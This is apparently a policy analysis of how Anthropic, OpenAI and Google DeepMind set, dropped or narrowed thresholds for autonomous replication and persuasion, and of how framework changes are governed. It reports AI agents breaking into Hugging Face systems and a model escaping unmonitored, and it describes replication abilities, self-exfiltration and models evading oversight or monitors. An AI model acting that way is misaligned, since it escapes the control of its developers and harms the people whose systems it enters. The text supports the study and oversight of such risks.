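Researchers were already testing for autonomous replication. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023), ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested four simple AI agents on 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

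ARC Evals also advised Anthropic on its first policy, including the policy's autonomy tests. So in 2023 a group of specialists had already begun to measure replication, which was not true of many other feared risks.

### How Anthropic turned a trigger into a checkpoint

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set two conditions, either of which would put a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one level above its models at the time. One was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The other was "autonomous replication in the lab", which Anthropic defined as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks covering basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world. A model also met this second condition if it could reach that score with further training and better tools that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

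This was meant as an early sign. The tests assumed that no human would step in to stop the model, which Anthropic said "limits the risk significantly". Even so, if a model had succeeded at them, Anthropic would have had to secure its weights against non-state attackers, and could not have released it until thorough expert testing found no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, did not appear to present a significant risk of self-replication.

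Anthropic then replaced the policy's "placeholder" test tasks before it revised the policy itself. It later disclosed the change, saying it considered the new tasks a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It acknowledged that, on one reading, its own rules required it to revise the policy as well.

According to a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a model passed a later Anthropic evaluation if it succeeded on half of five tasks. Success on a task meant completing it at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic called this pass mark a "yellow line", an early warning. The forum users disagreed about whether Anthropic had turned its original threshold into a mere warning. One concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but might have chosen a poor warning test.

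The company had to apply ASL-3 protections to a model that reached the threshold in the 2023 policy, but it may only have to run more tests on a model that crosses a warning line.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, removed replication as a trigger and added a threshold for AI research instead. A model would reach that threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. The policy also set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help.

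Anthropic still mentioned replication in the policy's full definition of the checkpoint, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. The definition describes these engineering skills as possible precursors to systems that earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". The 2023 threat model was therefore still in the document, but it no longer had its own threshold.

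When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it for the full AI research threshold and any additional risks, and would update its list of thresholds. It aimed to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place by then, which was a weaker commitment than the 2023 rule that required the protections.

Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had originally chosen replication in order to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these capabilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, objected that Anthropic had downgraded the threshold without explaining its reasoning. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic did give a reason, but it stated only its conclusion and not what it had learned in the intervening year.

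The conclusion is believable, because a model that completes half of a set of laboratory tasks with nobody trying to stop it is a long way from surviving on the internet. This justifies removing the 2023 threshold but does not explain why Anthropic didn't set a higher one. For example, Anthropic could have required ASL-3 for a model that could keep copies of itself running while a security team tried to shut them down.

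### What replaced replication at Anthropic

After 2024 Anthropic focused on models' ability to do AI research and on what a model might do inside the company. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatic acceleration. That May, Anthropic said the threat models behind the lower level generally involved "autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. In 2023 it had also worried about a model escaping during internal use.

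Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the whole set of thresholds, and none in the current edition concerns replication. The closest one covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. A model replicating itself on rented servers would probably not have that access or be relied on in that way, so this threshold would not cover it.

The AI research threshold also became much harder to reach. In 2024 a model could meet it by replacing an entry-level researcher. Now either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must accelerate dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic takes dramatic acceleration to mean two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if methods and computing power together normally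 improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. It admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The 2023 replication threshold was crude, but it did have a list of tasks and a pass mark.

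Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach the AI research threshold make a strong argument that those models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously. That argument would have to cover replication. But a model might be able to support itself and its copies long before it could replace a whole research staff.

### How OpenAI split model autonomy

OpenAI originally placed replication at the highest risk level in its 2023 model autonomy category, above Low, Medium and High. A model was rated Low if it could take single actions on instruction. A Medium model could carry out a chain of actions and acquire resources, for example by starting a rented server or completing a freelance job on Fiverr. A High model could do new and open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself.

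A model would reach Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", copy itself out despite the security measures of the time, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI reasoned that a model with either of the first two abilities would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

These levels measured two skills on one scale, but High depended only on machine-learning engineering. A model that was excellent at earning money and managing servers but poor at AI research would have stayed at Medium until it could replicate, then jumped to Critical. OpenAI would not have had an intermediate rating as a warning.

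In April 2025 OpenAI divided the category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It tracked only self-improvement, saying that this posed a distinct risk and needed different tests, and that the threat models for the other two were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny a Tracked Category receives. OpenAI thought they might qualify in the future.

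The difference in tests is a good reason to separate the risks. Testing whether a model can open a bank account shows little about whether it can do AI research. But this difference doesn't help decide which risks should be tracked, so the case for the demotion depends on the claim about immature threat models.

OpenAI applied that standard unevenly. It tracked self-improvement even though the consequences were "hard-to-predict". Google DeepMind had described replication similarly in 2024, warning of "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks". Neither company could specify who would be harmed or how, but OpenAI counted this only against replication.

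Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could replicate itself unless safeguards lowered the model's rating. Version 2 of the framework sets no threshold for replication.

### The level Google DeepMind dropped

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had the clearest replication threshold of the three. A model reached Autonomy level 1 if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind reasoned that such a model could do harm in many ways, and that a lack of resources would not limit the scale of that harm. If well-equipped criminals or other bad actors supported the model, stopping it could be especially difficult.

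Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) has no autonomy domain. Its main text does not mention the old autonomy level or explain its removal, and the version history in Google's 2026 edition gives only a date for version 2.0.

Version 2.0 did add two levels for deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Both levels concern "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control. For high-stakes uses of such a model, the company proposed having an automated monitor read its written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when such monitoring is no longer enough. Google DeepMind had no remedy for that level and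 listed developing one as future work.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google reused the description of the first level almost word for word for its stealth and situational awareness level. The second level has no counterpart there. The clearest remaining reference to the escape scenario is a remark that security measures also protect against "the risk of the model exfiltrating itself".

Google DeepMind may have decided that the new levels covered the most worrying part of the old one. To escape from Google's servers, a model would need knowledge of how they worked and the ability to avoid detection, so a test for stealth could give early warning.

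The new levels are a useful addition, but they don't replace the old one, which was about misuse. A model that is being misused doesn't need to hide from its operator. If a criminal downloaded a model with published weights and told it to earn money and copy itself, the model could reach Autonomy level 1 without showing any of the stealth that the new levels measure. A model could also be very good at deceiving its monitors but very bad at paying for a server.

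### The three paths compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | September 2023: early signs of replication in the lab trigger ASL-3 | December 2023: replication "in the wild" is Critical under model autonomy | May 2024: Autonomy level 1, for a model that runs copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Main change | October 2024: an AI research threshold and an autonomy checkpoint replace it | April 2025: self-improvement stays tracked; replication and long-range autonomy become Research Categories | February 2025: no autonomy domain; two levels for deceptive alignment |
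| Stated reason | Replication at the levels first considered does not call for ASL-3 | Threat model not mature enough | None in the framework's main text |
| Later changes | February 2026: new thresholds, none for replication | None known | April 2026: a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness |

### What OpenAI's definition leaves out

When OpenAI demoted autonomous replication, it also narrowed the definition. Version 2 counts replication only if it involves illegal acts and causes severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". This applies whether the model acts on instruction or on its own initiative.

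The 2023 definition of Critical did not require any harm. If a model did honest freelance work and used the income to run 50,000 copies of itself that nobody could shut down, it would have met that definition. The same model would not count under the 2025 definition, because it would have committed no crimes and hurt nobody.

Excluding tracked capabilities narrows the definition further. If the copies help terrorists make a pathogen, the harm belongs to the biological category, and if they attack a power grid, it belongs to cybersecurity. That leaves severe harm through other crimes, such as fraud, a condition that OpenAI's definition of severe harm makes very hard to meet. To do $200 billion of damage in a year, 10,000 copies would each have to steal $20 million, and a million copies would each have to steal $200,000. Banks, police forces and hosting companies would probably notice long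 before the losses reached that total.

The exclusion is sensible. OpenAI already has to put safeguards in place for a model that is High in cybersecurity, so rating the same attack again under replication would add little.

But some models could fall between the categories. A model slightly below High in cybersecurity might be able to break into poorly protected small businesses but not well-defended companies. One copy would be a nuisance, but thousands working around the clock, with no developer able to stop them, might do enormous damage. OpenAI would not rate the model High for cybersecurity based on its skill alone. If OpenAI read the exclusion broadly, it would not count the harm as replication either, because the model was using cyber skills.

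The wording is hard to interpret, even for close readers. Zvi Mowshowitz at first thought OpenAI meant to exclude any model that used tracked skills to replicate. He later wrote that he had been assured this was not what OpenAI meant.

### Is replication dangerous by itself?

Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that replication, long-range autonomy and self-improvement are distinct threats, but he thinks all three belong on the tracked list. He says the claim that the first two are too immature to track is clearly untrue, because autonomy was developing quickly and new test results suggested that models were close to being able to replicate.

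He objects more fundamentally to OpenAI's requirement that replication come with a specific additional danger. He thinks a company can't safely defend only against threats it can describe in detail, especially when they come from a capable system that can copy itself. He would restore the 2023 wording as the Critical threshold. A model would reach High if it could do what that wording describes when given explicit approaches to follow. If nobody could build a precise test, he would have OpenAI make a qualitative judgment.

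A defender of OpenAI could reply that replication harms people only through some further capability. To kill thousands of people, the copies would need something like a weapon or a cyberattack, and OpenAI already tracks the most likely of these threats. The defender could also object that, under the current rules, Mowshowitz's Critical threshold would require OpenAI to halt development of any model that could support itself online, even if the model had no dangerous skills.

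This reply is persuasive about where the harm comes from, but it overlooks how much the safeguards for the other categories depend on the developer keeping control of the model. For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI plans to use refusals, monitoring and access limits. Any of these could fail on a copy outside OpenAI's servers, because whoever ran the copy could train it to stop refusing.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. OpenAI regards any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and methods for getting more out of a model. It can retest a model on its own servers and add safeguards, but it can't do either for copies it doesn't control. A low rating in biology is therefore less reassuring for a model that can replicate than for one that can't.

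Replication is best understood as a threat to the safeguards for every other risk. That makes it eligible for OpenAI's research list, but it also makes the definition seem badly chosen, because OpenAI counts only the harm replication could do on its own. A High threshold requiring strong security for the weights and close monitoring would address the main danger without stopping development of a model merely because it could pay for its own hosting.

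### What later tests found

In April 2025, the same month as OpenAI's revision, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. It divides replication into four abilities: getting money and other resources, copying model weights out, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there.

Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies and hosts use, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups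 of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions.

The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later that year that success on these component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that these results came from controlled, simplified settings, and that a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. A failed step might also alert a bank or a hosting company, whereas in a test the model starts again. But a model that can make many attempts needs only one to succeed, and whoever runs it could help with obstacles such as identity checks.

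The system cards that Anthropic cites in 2026 provide less direct evidence, because they concern the AI research threshold that replaced replication. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it had noted in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

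This evidence probably shows that Opus 4.6 had passed the 2024 checkpoint, though not whether it could survive on rented servers. Anthropic had placed two-to-eight-hour engineering tasks well before the automation of a junior researcher, and had described them as a possible precursor to replication. In 2024 it had promised to update its thresholds to consider additional risks when a model reached the checkpoint. It revised the thresholds several times in 2025 and 2026 but did not add one for replication.

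### Why the evidence did not change the lists

The test results do not appear to have led any of the three companies to restore a replication threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had removed theirs before *RepliBench* came out, and neither put one back in later versions. OpenAI demoted replication in version 2 of its framework, dated the same month as *RepliBench*.

This is less surprising given the companies' stated reasons. Anthropic had said that the early signs of replication were not dangerous enough to require ASL-3, and OpenAI had said that it lacked a mature account of how replication would cause severe harm. Neither had said that models were too weak to replicate. Higher scores on *RepliBench* show that models are getting closer to being able to replicate, and they weaken any argument that this ability can't be measured, but they don't show what a model would do after replicating.

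The scores make that question more urgent. OpenAI has promised to develop its threat model for replication further. A detailed account of how copies outside a developer's control could defeat the safeguards for biological or cyber risks would address OpenAI's stated objection much more directly than another rise in test scores. But it would do so only if OpenAI also changed a definition that excludes harm done with biological or cyber capabilities.

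## Who decides on a change and what prompts it

OpenAI would have to revise the Preparedness Framework to put autonomous replication back on its list of tracked risk categories, and its chief executive could make that decision. Anthropic's board would have to approve a comparable change. Google does not name the people who would decide.

### How a change goes through OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't specify in its framework who may propose a change, so a researcher there who has written a detailed threat model for replication could presumably propose that the company track the risk. She could also wait for the next periodic review of the Research Categories, when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the results and considers whether to recommend changes.

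SAG reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. If the members can't agree, the chair can decide for the group. The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may reject SAG's advice.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports about it, and the board can reverse it or order a different course. But the board doesn't have to approve the change first, so the decision stands if the directors do nothing.

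SAG has little independence from the executive it advises. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that Leadership can renew. Leadership can also act without SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A chief executive who wanted to remove a risk category from the framework could therefore do so against SAG's advice, or before SAG had given any.

This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible and prevents the advisory group from stalling a good decision. But the chief executive rarely needs to bypass SAG to save time, because OpenAI has a fast track in which SAG speeds up its review of urgent cases. The board is the only real check, and it works only if the directors hear about a change and are willing to overrule the chief executive.

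OpenAI also uses the same procedure to remove a risk as to add one, although wrongly adding a risk and wrongly removing one have different consequences. If OpenAI tracks a risk that turns out to be minor, it wastes some testing and may delay a model. If it drops a risk that turns out to be serious, it may stop collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Requiring the board to approve removals in advance would be an easy safeguard against this.

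### Google and Anthropic

Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company has not followed it properly. The reviewers assess both questions, and Google may then change the framework's risk domains and capability levels.

At Google, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version of the framework. Google doesn't name these bodies or say whether they can reject a revision. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, so a disagreement can presumably be taken to more senior staff, but outsiders can't tell who would settle it.

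Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The officer is an employee responsible for making sure the policy is well designed and carried out. The board must approve the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in it. Anthropic may have changed this procedure when it rebuilt the policy in February 2026.

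| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Not specified; SAG reviews proposals and can recommend changes itself | Not specified; changes can follow a review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who approves it | The chief executive or a delegate | Not specified; unnamed governance bodies review the new version | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
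| Who can block it | The chief executive, by rejecting it; the board, by reversing it | Not specified | The board, by withholding approval |
| What the company's own rules require it to publish | Nothing specific to changes | Nothing specific to changes | The new version before it takes effect, and a log of the differences |

If the board does nothing, a change fails at Anthropic but goes ahead at OpenAI. A stricter procedure doesn't guarantee a longer list of risk categories, however, since Anthropic dropped its replication threshold in 2024 and its nuclear and radiological thresholds in 2026.

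A revision procedure also has no effect on changes that a company doesn't treat as revisions. For example, Anthropic replaced its replication test tasks early on, which changed what a model had to do to trigger the replication category but left the list of categories the same.

### Why companies revise their frameworks

OpenAI gave four reasons for revising its framework in April 2025. It expected to need reliable safeguards soon and had to plan them. It was releasing models more often, so it needed tests it could run quickly. More companies were building frontier models, which made sharing its thinking more important. It had also learned from a year of using the framework and watching others use theirs.

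None of these is a reason to drop persuasion or demote replication. A company revising its framework for one purpose can change its list of risk categories at the same time, and outsiders may never learn what prompted that change. The same happened with nuclear and radiological weapons in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

Scheduled reviews seem to matter less than the companies' rules suggest. Google has published four versions of its framework, each within nine months of the one before, which is more often than its yearly rule requires. Its version history doesn't list a scheduled review as the reason for any of the versions.

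OpenAI has been much slower. It promised in April 2025 to review its framework at least once a year, and version 2 still appeared to be current in December 2026, almost twenty months later. OpenAI may have kept the promise, because a review can end with no change. But it doesn't have to announce its reviews, so nobody outside the company can tell whether one took place.

New test results usually change how a company rates a model, not which risks it lists. In June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology, the company strengthened safeguards and expanded testing under its existing framework. Astra's results in August 2026 posed a greater challenge to the framework itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra was at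 Critical.

When OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version of its framework. In that version, OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified and written that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

Companies also copy from one another, and this has affected OpenAI's list of risk categories more directly than any published test result. OpenAI credits Meta as a partial source of the five criteria it used when it dropped persuasion, and OpenAI's capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's.

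Companies have copied from each other's frameworks, but their lists of risk categories still differ. A company can adopt a competitor's method and disagree about which risks qualify. Google cites the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as part of the discussion that informed its own, but of the three companies, only Google tracks manipulation.

Changes in the law can also prompt revisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document for regulators, commits the company to updating the document as legal requirements change.

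### The 2026 incidents and the announced rewrite

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Astra results came less than a month later. The events were separate, and OpenAI said Astra played no part in the break-in.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that both events had added urgency to its safety work and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It said it would "evolve" the document but gave no date. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was already rewriting the framework.

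According to Axios, OpenAI said its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in. This is believable for the framework, because Astra alone would have required an update.

The break-in exposed a different weakness in version 2, which requires little beyond secure weights during the development of models below Critical. Even a model at High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards only before large-scale internal use, which arguably doesn't include testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

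This was mainly a failure to apply safeguards early enough. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity, so adding the risk to the list would not have helped.

OpenAI began to fix the problem without waiting for a new framework. It now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High in cybersecurity, use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

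OpenAI added this substantial safeguard without changing its list of risks. A model's general capability triggers the duty, whereas most duties in version 2 depend on how a model scores against a listed risk. OpenAI would still have to monitor a very capable model during this work even if it scored below High in all three Tracked Categories.

In November OpenAI described further changes of this kind. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. OpenAI also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. SAG "may" review the company's decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board committee.

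OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 1 December. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page include a revised Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and an article on detecting misalignment, but no new framework. The three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories from April 2025 therefore still seem to apply.

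OpenAI has not said how the rewrite of its framework will affect the risk categories. In August it said the new document would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect future models and the environments they work in, but it did not mention adding, removing or redefining a category.

The break-in strengthens the case for tracking two of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. After July, OpenAI could no longer treat the kind of escape it warned about in 2025 as a distant possibility.

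OpenAI may instead rely more on general thresholds, which would make its list of risk categories less important. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) covers a proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before going beyond each limit.

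The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To help set it, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests.

A general threshold could catch a dangerous model even if nobody had foreseen the harm it would cause, which would partly address the objection that OpenAI's criteria exclude unforeseen risks. In other cases, though, it would be a poor substitute for a list of risk categories. Perplexity is weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and monitoring the model for disobedience won't stop a person from misusing it.

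### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was dealing with these events, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had set up the team under its 2023 framework to assess catastrophic risks from its models. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

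OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to the article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

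The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not dispute that it had divided the work among senior staff by subject. The two accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team could now see the whole picture, but if they all report to Jain, she at least should be able to.

Even if the *Financial Times* was right, OpenAI probably did not break its framework. Version 2 gives responsibilities to the Safety Advisory Group, Leadership and the board, and doesn't require a separate Preparedness team.

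The division of work could still affect the list. The three subjects the spokesperson named are the three Tracked Categories. People responsible for listed risks have good reason to improve the tests and safeguards for them, but less reason to argue for a new category that no one is responsible for. OpenAI may well have other staff who argue for new categories, since the spokesperson wasn't describing the whole organization. If it doesn't, proposals to add a risk will depend on someone taking an interest in a subject outside their job.

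### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can compare published versions of a framework and read the test results in system cards, but they can't see most of the reasoning that connects those results to changes in the framework. For persuasion, they could read how GPT-4.5 performed in OpenAI's games, but not what SAG advised or whether anyone objected.

OpenAI keeps a record of the decisions made by its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the reasons for them. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and of SAG's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. It's unclear whether they can also ask about SAG's recommendations on which risk categories to track, so an employee who wanted to know why persuasion was dropped might have no right to an answer.

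When Google alerts governments to a dangerous model, it may share its evaluation results and its plans for reducing the risk. It makes no similar statement about evidence for adding or dropping a risk category.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations much closer access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the assessment, they could examine unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They could also talk to some of the researchers responsible.

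Many safety researchers thought this fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

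Von Arx's criticism matters for decisions about the list because much of the evidence of how they were made is probably in conversations. A database of test results can't show that a researcher argued for tracking a risk and was overruled.

The assessors are also limited in what they can publish. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms Apollo Research described for its own work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

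These terms are reasonably good for judging a model, and Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors even though he thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The four are studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but none has been publicly assigned to examine how OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks.

Apollo's assignment bears most directly on which risks are on the list. Its team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. This subject is very similar to the Research Category for undermining safeguards. If Apollo found that models could do this undetected, SAG would have strong evidence for recommending that OpenAI track the risk. The public could read Apollo's findings, but OpenAI would not have to publish SAG's recommendation or explain why the chief executive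 had accepted or rejected it.

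## What happens to a risk after it leaves the list

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it moved its work against political manipulation to its other safety policies. Those policies mostly govern what people may do with a model, and most take effect after release. The framework had required OpenAI to assess how persuasive a model was before releasing it, and none of the other policies replaced that requirement.

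### The policies that now cover persuasion

OpenAI listed the other policies in the framework itself.

| Policy | What it does | When it acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave | Prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views | During training, and whenever someone uses the model | OpenAI |
| Ban on political campaigning and lobbying | Forbids customers to use OpenAI's tools for either purpose | After release | OpenAI |
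| Misuse investigations | OpenAI looks for influence operations on its platform and disrupts them | After release | OpenAI |
| Content provenance | Records where a piece of media came from | When someone makes or publishes the media | The C2PA coalition for its standard; legislatures for the bills OpenAI supported |

Only the Model Spec clearly affects a model before its release. It was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model on many examples of how the Spec's principles apply in real situations. OpenAI published a revised Spec that autumn.

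The campaigning ban applies to customers. An honest campaign manager may obey it, but a foreign government running fake accounts will not. In that case, the ban mainly gives OpenAI grounds to close the accounts once it has found them.

Investigators are responsible for finding influence operations that use OpenAI's models. OpenAI publishes reports on the misuse it disrupts, and the framework links to one from February 2025. These reports are good evidence that such operations exist, but they don't reliably show how many there are, since OpenAI can only describe the ones it catches.

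The provenance work is the least direct of the four. Part of it was also out of date, because OpenAI cited a California bill from the 2023–24 legislative session, which had ended months earlier.

The two usage rules are also narrower than the category they replaced. Both are about politics, whereas the 2023 category also covered scams and the extraction of secrets. OpenAI deals with some of this elsewhere, and for Astra it tested how the model responds to requests for help committing fraud.

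OpenAI can change its three policies more easily than it can change the framework. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) normally reviews revisions to the framework itself but has no such role for the Model Spec or the usage rules, so OpenAI could permit political campaigning without consulting the group.

### Duties before and after

We can better see what persuasion lost by comparing its current status with its status under the 2023 framework and with the status it would have had if OpenAI had kept it as a Tracked Category.

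| Duty | Persuasion, December 2023 to April 2025 | A Tracked Category since April 2025 | Persuasion since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, for each covered deployment | No |
| Thresholds | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | None |
| Release bar | No release above Medium with safeguards on | No release at High until safeguards are sufficient | None |
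| Limit on development | No further development at Critical with safeguards on | No further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None |
| SAG review | Yes | Yes, of test results and safeguards | None required |
| Published scores | Yes, in system cards | Yes, for major deployments, with some redactions | None promised |
| Board oversight | Yes, of decisions under the framework | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | No specific role |

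The middle column shows that persuasion would have lost its strict release bar even if it had stayed on the list. OpenAI dropped that bar for every risk in April 2025 and called its old method of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". It now asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If persuasion had been a Tracked Category, OpenAI could still have released a model that reached High, as long as it had concluded that the safeguards would work.

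The main change is that OpenAI no longer has to determine whether a model reaches High for persuasion or, if it does, show the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that monitoring and refusals would contain the risk.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 had all scored at those levels for persuasion. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have tested models like these and published the results, but it would not have been required to add safeguards. The explanation is a little odd, because OpenAI had increased its monitoring for persuasion in response to o3-mini's Medium rating.

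Anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected violation of the framework, and the company promises to track the report and investigate it appropriately. But an employee who thinks a new model is dangerously persuasive no longer has a commitment in the framework to cite. Nuclear weapons, which OpenAI demoted in the same revision, are still a Research Category with some refusal testing.

### What the system cards report

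OpenAI tested and reported persuasion for o3-mini and GPT-4.5, the last two models in this comparison that it released under the old framework. The *o3-mini system card* shows why the tests were inconvenient. OpenAI ran the two persuasion tests that used human evaluators on a nearly finished version of the model, and judged that the results still applied at launch because the later changes were small. It ran everything else on the launched version, except red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

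Tests with people take time to organize, and OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion, but automated biology questions fit a fast schedule better than a panel of human judges does.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its preparedness findings with each frontier release, "just as we've done" for models including o3-mini and GPT-4.5. Those earlier findings had included persuasion, but the promise now applied to a shorter list of risks that left it out.

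OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* already refers to version 2 of the framework. That version required OpenAI to publish results on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for o3 and o4-mini, and for GPT-5 in August 2025. It did not require results on persuasion for any of these models.

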